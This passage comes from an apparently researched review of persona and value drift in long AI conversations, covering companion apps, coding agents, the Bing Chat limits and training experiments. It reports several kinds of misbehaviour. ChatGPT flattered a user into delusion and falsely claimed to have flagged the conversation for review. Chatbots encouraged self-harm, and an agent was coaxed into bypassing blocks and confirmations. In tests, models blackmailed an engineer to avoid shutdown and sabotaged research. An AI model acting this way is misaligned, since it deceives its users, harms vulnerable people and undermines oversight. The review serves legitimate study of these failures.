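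The chatbots in that study were also reacting to each other, so conversation length was not the only thing that changed. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided this problem by preparing the user's messages in advance. They gave seven models eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, and ran each dialogue for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character about itself in half of the dialogues and asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe, in the rest.

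The models gradually became less consistent in playing their characters in both kinds of dialogue, and the decline was larger when they were helping with tasks. Even the longest dialogue fit within the model's context window, so the model always had access to its instructions. Part of the difference may be that an in-character answer to an interview question gives the model another example of the character to follow, while a recipe shows little of the character. Replies to tasks may also have been longer, which would have made the instructions a smaller share of the context.

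The researchers ran the same dialogues with no assigned character as a baseline. As the dialogues went on, the characters' scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the scores that fit the character and towards the baseline. Models playing a character at first answered more harmful questions than the baseline did, but they refused more of them later and ended up close to the baseline.

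So the models were mostly returning to their trained default. Dilution can help explain why, because an assigned character exists only in the context, while training has built the Assistant into the weights. The return had a drawback in the interview dialogues, where models also refused more harmless questions as the conversation got longer.

### When models talk to each other

If models tend to return to a default, two copies of the same model talking without a human should settle into a state characteristic of that model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) tested this with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, in which one speaker supported a claim and the other opposed it. Seven models debated copies of themselves and, in other runs, different models.

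The researchers converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic. The resulting numbers depended more on how a model argued than on the topic. Debates between copies of the same model started in similar places, then moved apart, with each model moving toward its own region. This also happened when both speakers were neutral discussants, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

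Ko and Geiping measured how distinct these regions were with a basin separation score. They treated the final replies from a model's debates with itself as a cloud of points and compared it with the nearest cloud from another model. The score is the average squared distance between points in the two clouds, divided by the average squared distance of the model's own points from their centre. They took scores above one as a sign of separation, and the scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

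But this score can't fall below one, even if two models end in exactly the same places. Suppose two models each have endpoints at −1 and 1 on a line. Each model's own spread is 1. The squared distances between the two sets are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2, so both models score 2 although their endpoints are identical. In general,

score = 1 + (other model's spread + squared distance between centres) / own spread.

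Four of the eight published scores are below 2, so they are weak evidence of separate regions. The repeated runs and the way the paths diverge are better evidence.

It is also unclear whether the regions are attractors in the strict sense, meaning that a model returns to its region after being pushed out. All the debates started from a neutral statement about the topic. Researchers could test this by pairing a model with a different partner for ten turns, then replacing the partner with a copy of the model and checking whether the original model returns to its region.

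Where a model ended up in a debate depended partly on its partner. When two different models debated each other, they ended on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. Ko and Geiping also measured how far each model moved towards its partner's usual endpoint, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means all the way. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27.

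Some of this movement would appear even if partners had no influence. If a model happens to end one debate far from its normal region, its next debate will probably end closer to that region, and so usually closer to its partner's region too. This affects both members of a pair, so the difference between their movements is more informative than either movement alone. Claude Haiku pulled each of its five partners more than they pulled it, although the difference was tiny for Qwen 3.5.

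Models picked up habits of speech from their debate partners, according to a language model that judged the replies. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners started to do the same. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

Opinions followed a different pattern. After every turn, each model rated its own stance on the topic from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were given, and GPT sometimes became more supportive of a claim it was supposed to oppose. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout even as its replies became more like its partner's, so a model can take on another model's way of talking without taking on its opinion.

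### Spiritual bliss

The best-known example of models settling into a shared pattern comes from Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model. According to Ko and Geiping, more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude followed the same course. The copies first explored philosophy, then thanked each other, and finally exchanged symbols with an extremely small vocabulary. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

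One proposed explanation is that each copy returns its partner's positive tone slightly more strongly. If every reply were 10% more intense than the one before, the intensity would be about 17 times as high after 30 replies. Most of that growth would come late, so a reader might see a sudden change near the end even though the same rule applied throughout.

The same arithmetic may explain why a model might do this with a copy of itself but not with most people. If the model raises the intensity of the tone by 10% and its partner lowers it by 20%, each exchange multiplies the intensity by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so it fades. An equally enthusiastic user could keep the intensity growing.

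The pattern is strong evidence that the conversations tend to converge on similar endings, but it is weaker evidence about values because gratitude and mystical language are partly a matter of style.

### Companions that lose the thread

AI companion products offer a continuing relationship with one character, so their users have more reason than most to expect that character to stay the same. In *Best Friends, Not Forever*, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,008 conversations with 27 such characters, using four models and nine interaction schedules. They also varied the kind of memory the companion had of earlier conversations.

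The researchers used a 102-item questionnaire and judged the companion's replies turn by turn to test whether it stayed in character. They tested its memory of the relationship separately, with 110 questions about what had happened, including some about what would have followed if events had gone differently. No model reliably stayed in character or remembered the relationship, and no memory setting consistently fixed the problem.

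The companions answered 44.4% of the questions about the relationship correctly. If all of those questions had four options, a companion that knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score about the same. On questions about the user's state, the companions did little better than guessing. Forgetting facts about the user, such as a change of job, is a serious fault in a companion, but it doesn't mean the companion's values have changed.

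The questionnaire and the turn-by-turn judgements also differed on how well companions kept their characters, and the results depended on which model judged. A companion might describe itself as blunt when asked directly but stop being blunt in conversation. A study that used only the questionnaire could miss this drift.

### Values in a simulated society

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, measured values more directly. They built about 1,200 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey. Each persona had a position on two scales. One ran from traditional to secular values, and the other ran from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. The personas then took part in an average of six conversations each, on subjects such as retirement age and water limits for farmers. After each conversation,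 the model saved a summary that included any effect on the persona's values.

A language model judged the values each persona expressed in its first two conversations and then over its whole history. Under the strict criterion, a persona had to lean clearly towards its assigned side.

| Model | Expressed the assigned values at the start | Drifted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
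| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

Most personas did not express their assigned values at the start, and few changed after that. In a test with 82 personas, removing demographic details such as age and religion raised the share that started with their assigned values to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini. The models may have been responding more to demographic stereotypes than to the values they were assigned.

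The low drift rates don't prove that values hold in one long conversation. The conversations averaged fewer than ten turns, and each new one reintroduced the persona description and the saved summary. The model also had instructions to compare the other speaker's values with its own at every turn, which would help remind it of its own values.

The measurement could miss changes too. The first two conversations contain about 19 turns in total, so a persona that lost its values midway through the first would probably count as never having had them. The whole history includes those two conversations, which make up about a third of it on average, so a later change looks smaller than it was. A change that reversed itself might not show up at all.

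The share of personas with traditional and survival values rose from the assigned 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%, depending on the model. In contrast, Atif and colleagues cite several studies in which models leaned towards Western, liberal views even when playing other characters. Perhaps discussions about jobs and prices draw out concerns about security. The researchers had no baseline without assigned values, so they can't separate the effect of the topics from the models' own leanings.

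### When and how to remind a model of its role

If a character fades because its instructions lose influence, repeating them should help. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested this in 1,200 conversations in which one of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, and after every four turns, four language models rated how strongly the student showed 18 symptoms.

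The researchers compared reminders on a fixed schedule with reminders that depended on the ratings. They also varied the content, and compared each version with conversations that had no reminders:

| What the model received | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to follow its persona | 22–27% |
| The full persona description again | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the behaviours that had changed | 87% |

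Intervening only once the ratings showed drift worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule. Knowing what had changed seemed to help much more than knowing when to intervene.

The 87% may exaggerate the benefit, though, because another model wrote the new instructions using the target and current rating for each of the 18 symptoms, and the researchers used the same ratings to measure success. Independent observers who didn't use the symptom list could check whether the character as a whole had become more consistent.

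It is also unclear how long each reminder's effect lasted. The software removed each reminder once the model had written its next reply. On the fixed schedule, reminders directly affected three of the student's 14 replies, all in blocks that the judges rated. The overall reduction could therefore come partly from a brief improvement right after each reminder. The blocks between reminders would show whether the improvement lasted, because a removed reminder could affect them only through replies already in the conversation.

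Repeating a persona instruction may not always be necessary. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* compared regular reminders with a single persona instruction and found no detectable difference in its main safety score. The pilot was small and used simulated personas, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Why the results seem to clash

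When a model drifts from an assigned character, it can be moving back towards its trained one. Suppose an operator tells a model to play a negotiator who cares only about winning, and by turn 40 the model is recommending a fair compromise. A researcher could correctly record this as a failure to keep the role or as a return to the priorities of the Assistant, the model's trained character, depending on which they were measuring.

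The studies measured different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their findings. Li and colleagues and Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured how well models kept to a role that existed only in the context. Ko and Geiping mostly measured how models talk, and found that models have characteristic styles that a conversation partner can partly change. Atif and colleagues measured broad value positions, but most of their personas already did not match their assigned positions before the researchers began looking for drift. In one conversation, a model could gradually drop its role, settle into its usual style and keep the same values.

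But models don't always end long conversations at their trained default. Lu and colleagues saw models with no assigned role move away from the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis in emotional and philosophical conversations. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the default persona also changes in long coding sessions. The weakening influence of instructions can't explain these cases, because the models had no assigned character to lose. These cases matter more for the safety of an ordinary assistant than whether a model can stay in an assigned character.

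Telling the two kinds of movement apart requires comparing the model in character with the same model in the same conversation without an assigned role. Luz de Araujo and colleagues made this comparison and found that the model's default behavior can also shift. In the task dialogues, the quality of answers to general requests eventually fell both with and without a character, so some of what looks like a weakening persona may be a broader decline over long conversations.

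### Which studies could catch a sudden change

To find a jump, researchers need frequent measurements within each conversation. The studies differ greatly in this respect:

| Study | What the researchers measured, and when | Could it reveal a sudden change? |
|---|---|---|
| Ko and Geiping | Style and stance at every turn | Yes, in individual debates |
| Wu and colleagues | Role-keeping at every turn, plus a questionnaire | Yes, from the turn-by-turn judgements |
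| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Role-keeping in every reply; personality and safety at ten points | Yes for role-keeping; otherwise only to within about 11 rounds |
| Leins and colleagues | Symptoms in each block of four turns | Only to within a block |
| Atif and colleagues | Values in the first two conversations and in the whole history | No |

Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds, but their result doesn't show whether it happened in a single round. Even the studies with frequent measurements mostly report averages, which can hide jumps. For instance, GPT became more supportive of claims it was meant to oppose, but the average curve can't show whether it changed sides in one turn or gradually.

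Labelling each reply can also reveal brief changes. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), researchers labelled 4,338 replies from 449 sessions with a care assistant for older adults. They found 455 replies that drifted from the assistant's intended function, boundaries or process, grouped into 214 episodes that averaged about two replies each. In most types of session, drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle of the conversation. Comparing only the first and last replies would have missed many of these episodes, because the assistant usually returned to its role within a few turns.

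## Long sessions with real users

A coding agent can work with one person for hours, and a session can run to thousands of messages, far more than in the simulated conversations. For ContextEcho, Ding and colleagues collected 57 long sessions from 29 people who had used Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI in their own work. Most of the sessions were software projects, and eight were research or writing. In the longest, the user took 2,484 turns.

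### Questions put to a copy

Ding and colleagues copied a session up to a chosen point, asked the copy one question and then discarded the copy, so that the question would not disturb the work in the original session. Questions included what the model's favourite programming language was and whether it ever got tired of helping with bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to an assistant's usual manner. On the favourite-language question, an answer scored 3 if the model said it had no personal favourites before comparing some languages, and 0 if it picked Python and defended the choice.

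Each model also answered the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length, split into the same pattern of turns. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session.

The researchers compared 23 models on one session of 9,643 steps, where a step is one message from the user or the agent. They measured 22 of the models at 12 points and the other at one. For 17 of the 23, the average gap was at least 0.30 points. These five show the range:

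| Model | Score after filler | Score after the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

Neither the developer nor the use of step-by-step reasoning predicted the size of the gap. A small gap can be misleading. Llama kept the assistant's manner after the real session, but Opus 4.1's gap was small because it had already lost most of that manner after the filler, so its score had little room to fall.

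A long context seems to loosen a model's manner even when the text is meaningless. Across the wider set of sessions, the gap was 0.20 when the comparison was with filler and 0.68 when it was with no earlier text.

### Soon after the start

To find out when the change begins, Ding and colleagues tested four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps, with 25 answers for each score. The gaps at five of those points were:

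| Steps so far | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.5 had changed after a single message, too early for gradual drift over a conversation. Sonnet 4.6 changed somewhere between steps 5 and 25. This session averaged about eight steps per user turn, so the change took three turns or fewer, which is close to an abrupt shift. But each score has a margin of error of about 0.45 points, and all the scores come from one session.

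The gap persisted once it appeared. In a larger test with Claude Sonnet 5, none of the 57 sessions showed a large increase from start to finish, and the average gap was slightly smaller in the last third than in the first. In most of these measurements, the model received a fixed amount of text instead of the whole history, which would tend to keep the gap level. With full histories, the average change from start to end was 0.01 points, but the margin of error was nearly 0.2.

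When a long session fills the context, the software replaces the earlier messages with a summary, a step called compaction. If the drift depends on the accumulated messages, compaction should reduce it. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 points, too little to distinguish from no change. But in the session used to compare the models, the researchers took the later measurement 100 steps after each compaction. Some models drift within 25 steps, so a brief reset could have ended before that measurement.

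### The kind of text, not the history

Ding and colleagues also replaced the real history with a shuffled version, or with text from an unrelated session. Neither change made a detectable difference to the gap. On this measure, the gap seems to depend on the context containing real agent work, rather than on what happened in the session or in what order.

This is evidence against a gradual build-up in which each small concession makes the next more likely, because a build-up would depend on the particular events and their order. It fits better with the view that some kinds of text make a personal, opinionated answer more likely, much as examples do in the many-shot experiments. There is also no sign of hysteresis here.

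Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the agent's side of the session used to compare the 23 models, so most of them were continuing another model's transcript and may partly have been copying its voice. Claude Code sessions also moved Sonnet 5 about twice as far as Codex sessions did. Ding and colleagues say they have not tested how far each model would drift over a session of its own.

### What a reminder restores

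The researchers then inserted a reminder of about 78 tokens. It told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and it included an example of a one-line computer command. Placebo reminders had the same four-message structure but dealt with unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres. Sonnet 5's average scores were:

| What the researchers inserted | Score (0–3) |
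|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: writing note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: converting units | 2.00 |
| Placebo: making numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The reminder | 2.91 |
| Its instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and a half of the reminder's improvement, so part of the effect is a general reset that any short, orderly exchange can cause. Much of the rest may be the model obeying the reminder. A model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally deny having a favourite language, and that denial raises its score. The reminder even raised the scores of models that had barely drifted.

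The effect lasted. Sonnet 4.5 still had top scores after 20 more turns, and Sonnet 5's scores stayed high about 100 messages later. Restating the session's original goal helped less, and that benefit faded.

The reminder's content made almost no difference to how often Sonnet 5 followed strict formatting instructions, such as producing a table with exact columns. It followed them in 82% of tests with no reminder, 90% with the reminder and 89% with the unit-conversion placebo.

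### A change of manner

None of this shows that the models' values changed. Choosing Python over another language doesn't show how a model ranks security against freedom, and none of the 25 questions in the full set required a choice between competing values. Ding and colleagues say that they measured a manner of responding and do not assume that any underlying persona changed. The models also still identified themselves much as before, with an average gap of only 0.09 on questions about who or what they were.

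The measured size of the change in manner depends on which model judges it. Across all 57 sessions, Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.17 when Sonnet 4.6 scored them. Other judging models gave averages as low as −0.12, which would mean real sessions made the model slightly more assistant-like. The judges agreed more on how the models ranked by drift. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest of any model, while Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01, so newer models are not consistently steadier.

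The researchers also steered Qwen3-32B back towards the Assistant end of the axis that Lu and colleagues had found. Its activations moved as intended, but its answers became slightly less assistant-like. The test covered only one model steered at one layer, but it suggests that a model's position on the axis and this manner of speaking can change separately.

The change in manner still causes problems. When asked for a single command with no introduction, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 53 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. This is a nuisance for a programmer whose software expects a bare command, but it is a failure to follow a format rather than a change in the model's priorities.

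### Bing Chat and its turn limits

Ordinary chatbots have changed in more alarming ways. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot (Microsoft, 2023). Within about a week, the chatbot had answered several questions from one user and then, after the user mentioned being a journalist, said that it felt "betrayed and angry" (Prakash, 2023).

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts about the launch, acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive or reply in a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft suggested that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, or that the model could be reflecting the tone of the user's messages. Confusion would tend to build up over a session, but mirroring the user could change the model's tone in one reply.

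Microsoft soon limited sessions to five turns, after which the software cleared the context. It said only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and described the limit as a response to "a handful of cases". It also admitted that its internal testing would not typically have included such long sessions. Microsoft later raised the limit to six turns, and Digital Trends reported a further rise to ten on 8 March.

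The transcripts that users chose to publish prove that the chatbot could turn hostile, but not how often it did. The link between hostility and long sessions also doesn't show that length was the cause. Suppose every reply has a 0.1% chance of being hostile, however long the session has lasted. A five-turn session would have a 0.5% chance of containing a hostile reply, and a 50-turn session a 4.9% chance. The long session would be about ten times as likely to contain one, even though the model never drifted. A turn limit would reduce hostile replies whether or not the model drifts, since it also gives users less time to provoke them.

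### Company figures on long conversations

Developers can see far more conversations than users choose to publish. In its statement *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should prevent.

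Since the weights stay the same, only the training's influence on replies weakens in a long context. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that this happened, because the company had little reason to invent a fault in its own product. But OpenAI gave no rate, and the example would fit either a gradual decline or a single failure.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations. OpenAI based these on real situations and chose them because models were likely to fail, so the failure rate can't be used to estimate how often ordinary long conversations go wrong. The announcement also estimated that 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this figure doesn't measure how often the model responded badly to them.

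OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported further progress in May, with safe responses in long single conversations improving by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. Without a starting rate, the 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

These later tests also checked whether the model responded differently when earlier messages had changed the meaning of a later request, such as a harmless-sounding question from someone who had spoken of hurting another person. A model that answered every question as it would in a fresh chat would fail, since the developer wants some shifts within a conversation.

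Figures and transcripts from a product may also reflect more than one model. In September 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had begun testing a system that could switch to another model for a sensitive message and then switch back. A transcript from that period might therefore show a sudden change of tone even though no model had changed. Safety filters can have a similar effect. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes a case from earlier that year in which ChatGPT appeared to encourage a man's delusions and anger until its filters activated and it urged him to seek help.

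### A million words with ChatGPT

The best-documented individual case is Allan Brooks's. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reports that he talked to it for 300 hours over 21 days, which is about 14 hours a day. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission and notes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) that they are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined.

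ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to contact government agencies about security flaws he believed he had found, and to build a tractor beam. When he realised that it had misled him and demanded that it report this to OpenAI, it said it was escalating the conversation for review. It later told him that it had submitted several critical flags. Both claims were false, because ChatGPT had no way to request a human review, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler.

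The same tendency to agree with the user explains both sides of ChatGPT's apparent reversal. It fed Brooks's delusion by telling him that his discovery was real while he believed in it. After he changed his mind and wanted the harm reported, it told him that it was reporting it.

The model also probably didn't start out much less agreeable. Nolan cites Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thought that the model behind ChatGPT at the time agreed with Brooks too readily. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Neither comment suggests that a well-balanced model gradually became too agreeable. According to Adler, OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so the company could have detected the problem whether or not it grew with time.

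Brooks eventually broke free with the help of Google's Gemini. Gemini did not have ChatGPT's three weeks of history with him, but it was also a different model, and either difference could explain why it saw what ChatGPT did not. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, thinks that chatbots in long conversations can find it hard to recognise that they have wandered into absurdity, according to Longreads. A better comparison would have put Brooks's claims to the same version of ChatGPT in a new chat with no stored memories.

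### Nineteen harmed users

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied a larger set of transcripts, with 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them from a support group. A language model labelled every message for 28 features. One of these, a chatbot describing itself as sentient, appeared in 21.2% of chatbot messages. The model's labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' own, about as well as the researchers agreed with one another.

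The original paper found signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, while the summary of the conference version by Moore and colleagues gives more than 70%. Either figure limits how much the chatbots could have drifted. Even if every message in the second half was sycophantic, at least 60% of messages in the first half must have been too at an overall rate of 80%, or at least 40% at a rate of 70%. So the chatbots were already often sycophantic early on, unless they changed so early that the messages before the change make up only a small part of the logs.

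Romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards on these subjects may weaken over many turns, but also that such messages may keep people talking. In the logs, a romantic message from either side predicted that the rest of the conversation would last more than twice as long. If romantic messages make conversations longer, they will be more common in long ones even if the model's tendency to send them never changes. Johnson and Huo found that length did not predict undesirable replies, which also supports this second explanation.

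The chatbots also responded strongly to recent messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to do so in its next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Lu and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the latest message in simulated conversations, including therapy-like ones.

Safeguards failed often in these logs. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. These rates could result from safeguards that weakened as conversations got longer or from safeguards that were unreliable from the first message. The rates also can't be applied to chatbot users in general, because Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion.

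### One conversation or hundreds

The 19 users had 4,761 conversations, or about 250 each, averaging 82 messages per conversation. A decline that looks continuous was therefore usually spread over many separate chats. A change can pass from one chat to the next only if something carries it, such as stored memories, a summary or the user. One participant asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations. The participant was restoring the persona each time, so its survival is weak evidence of how long it would have lasted by itself.

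ChatGPT now keeps short notes about earlier signs of danger for use in later chats. It stores these "safety summaries" for a limited time and uses them only when a serious risk arises. OpenAI reports that in tests where the signs of risk were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

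Drift is harder to identify in companion apps, because users can design the character themselves. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) draws on transcripts that users of Replika and Character.AI donated, but these don't include each character's settings. If a companion is possessive at message 500, a researcher can't tell whether it became possessive during the conversation or its creator designed it that way. The same project also uses 386 transcripts from 110 people who talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot every week for four weeks. Researchers at least know how that chatbot was set up, with memory across sessions and only minimal instructions.

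*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* (Yao, 2026) argues that over long use a system's replies depend more and more on past interaction and less on the user's current message. The paper offers a theory and an imagined example rather than measurements. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) gives a concrete case with OpenClaw, an agent that keeps notes about its user in a memory file. Over a session of routine requests, the user encouraged the agent to act first, ask for confirmation less often and look for a way around anything that blocked it. By the end, the agent had written these habits into its long-term memory, though no single message caused the change.

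Starting a new conversation would not undo that change, because the agent would read the same notes again. The new chat would look empty to the user, but the agent would already be less inclined to ask permission.

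## Training experiments on how firmly a character is set

An agent's saved notes can carry a change into later chats, but its weights determine how it responds to those notes. Activation capping and reminders work only while something outside the model keeps applying them. To make a character stay stable without such help, a developer has to train the model differently. Several experiments since 2025 have compared ways to do this.

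### What developers want to hold still

Developers want a model to change in some ways during a conversation. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks models to use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

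Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to pressure, where OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails its users, but one that privately decides what they "really" want undermines their agency. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its guess about their later opinion as a decision they have already made.

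The Spec also ranks its rules. Mowshowitz explains that users can explicitly override user-level principles and that context alone can override guidelines, while root-level rules come only from the Spec. A model that drops a guideline at turn 30 because of what the user has told it is doing what OpenAI wants, but dropping a root-level rule for the same reason would be a failure.

Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude. The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes it as the final authority on how Claude should behave and as giving the reasons behind each value. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Both documents state how the companies intend their models to behave. OpenAI admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt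 das Erinnern* (2026).

### Practice, advice and principles

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out. They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three kinds of dilemma: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

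The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced dilemmas much like the test and did nothing wrong. Claude generated the dilemmas. In another version, the researchers told the assistant to think about honesty and established rules as it wrote its replies, then deleted those instructions before training. These replies discussed the ethics of the situation more openly.

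The last dataset put the user in the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, Claude advises a security architect at a power company on whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, replies that avoid the bad act | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, replies that also reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
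| More data of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the best of the practice data, with about 1/28 as much text. It also did better in an automated audit of a wider range of misbehaviour, where training on practice dilemmas similar to the test had not helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same weakness as the models trained only on practice dilemmas. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like the test, and its blackmail rate fell to almost zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

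Kutasov and colleagues think the advice carried over because it taught the model why some actions are better than others. One result supports this. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and when the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below the starting rate. So changing the situation from action to advice achieved little by itself. But the rewriting may have improved the advice's conclusions as well as its reasons, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

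The researchers also trained models on documents before teaching them to chat. Some imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts consistent with the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries and keeping its composure in an ordinary but difficult conversation. In the best version, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

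Their explanation is that a model in a situation its later training didn't cover relies on what it learned in pre-training, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Better training documents give it something better to rely on. In one test, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, which suggests that the safety training was partly tied to the Claude character.

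Long conversations can move a model away from its trained character. Training that covers only that character may then lose its influence, but training that improves the behavior the model falls back to might limit the damage. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think", so it was not fully attached to the character.

### A partial likeness to inoculation

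The advice data resembles McGuire's inoculation with weak objections and replies. The user offers a reason for breaking a rule, the reply answers it, and the protection extends to cases the training didn't include. In an even closer parallel, Kutasov and colleagues placed an instruction to stop at nothing to achieve one's goals before well-behaved replies in the training data. The instruction normally makes misbehaviour more likely, but they report that training the model to behave well despite it reduced misbehaviour further.

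However, McGuire attacked people's beliefs afterwards and measured how strongly they still held them. In Anthropic's dilemmas, the temptation comes from the situation, and the tests don't measure how well the model resists a person who keeps arguing after it declines.

Someone who successfully defends a belief can remember the defence and use it again in another discussion, but a successful defence helps a model only while it remains in the context.

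Knowledge may protect models' values less reliably than it protects people's. Researchers treat knowledge of a subject as one sign of a strong attitude. In Anthropic's experiments, models that remembered the constitution better also blackmailed less, but reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good replies, improved their recall of the constitution without improving their answers to open-ended questions.

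### Whether the effects survive more training

Kutasov and colleagues trained four versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning. The three that had first been trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage over the fourth. This was a mild test, because the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour.

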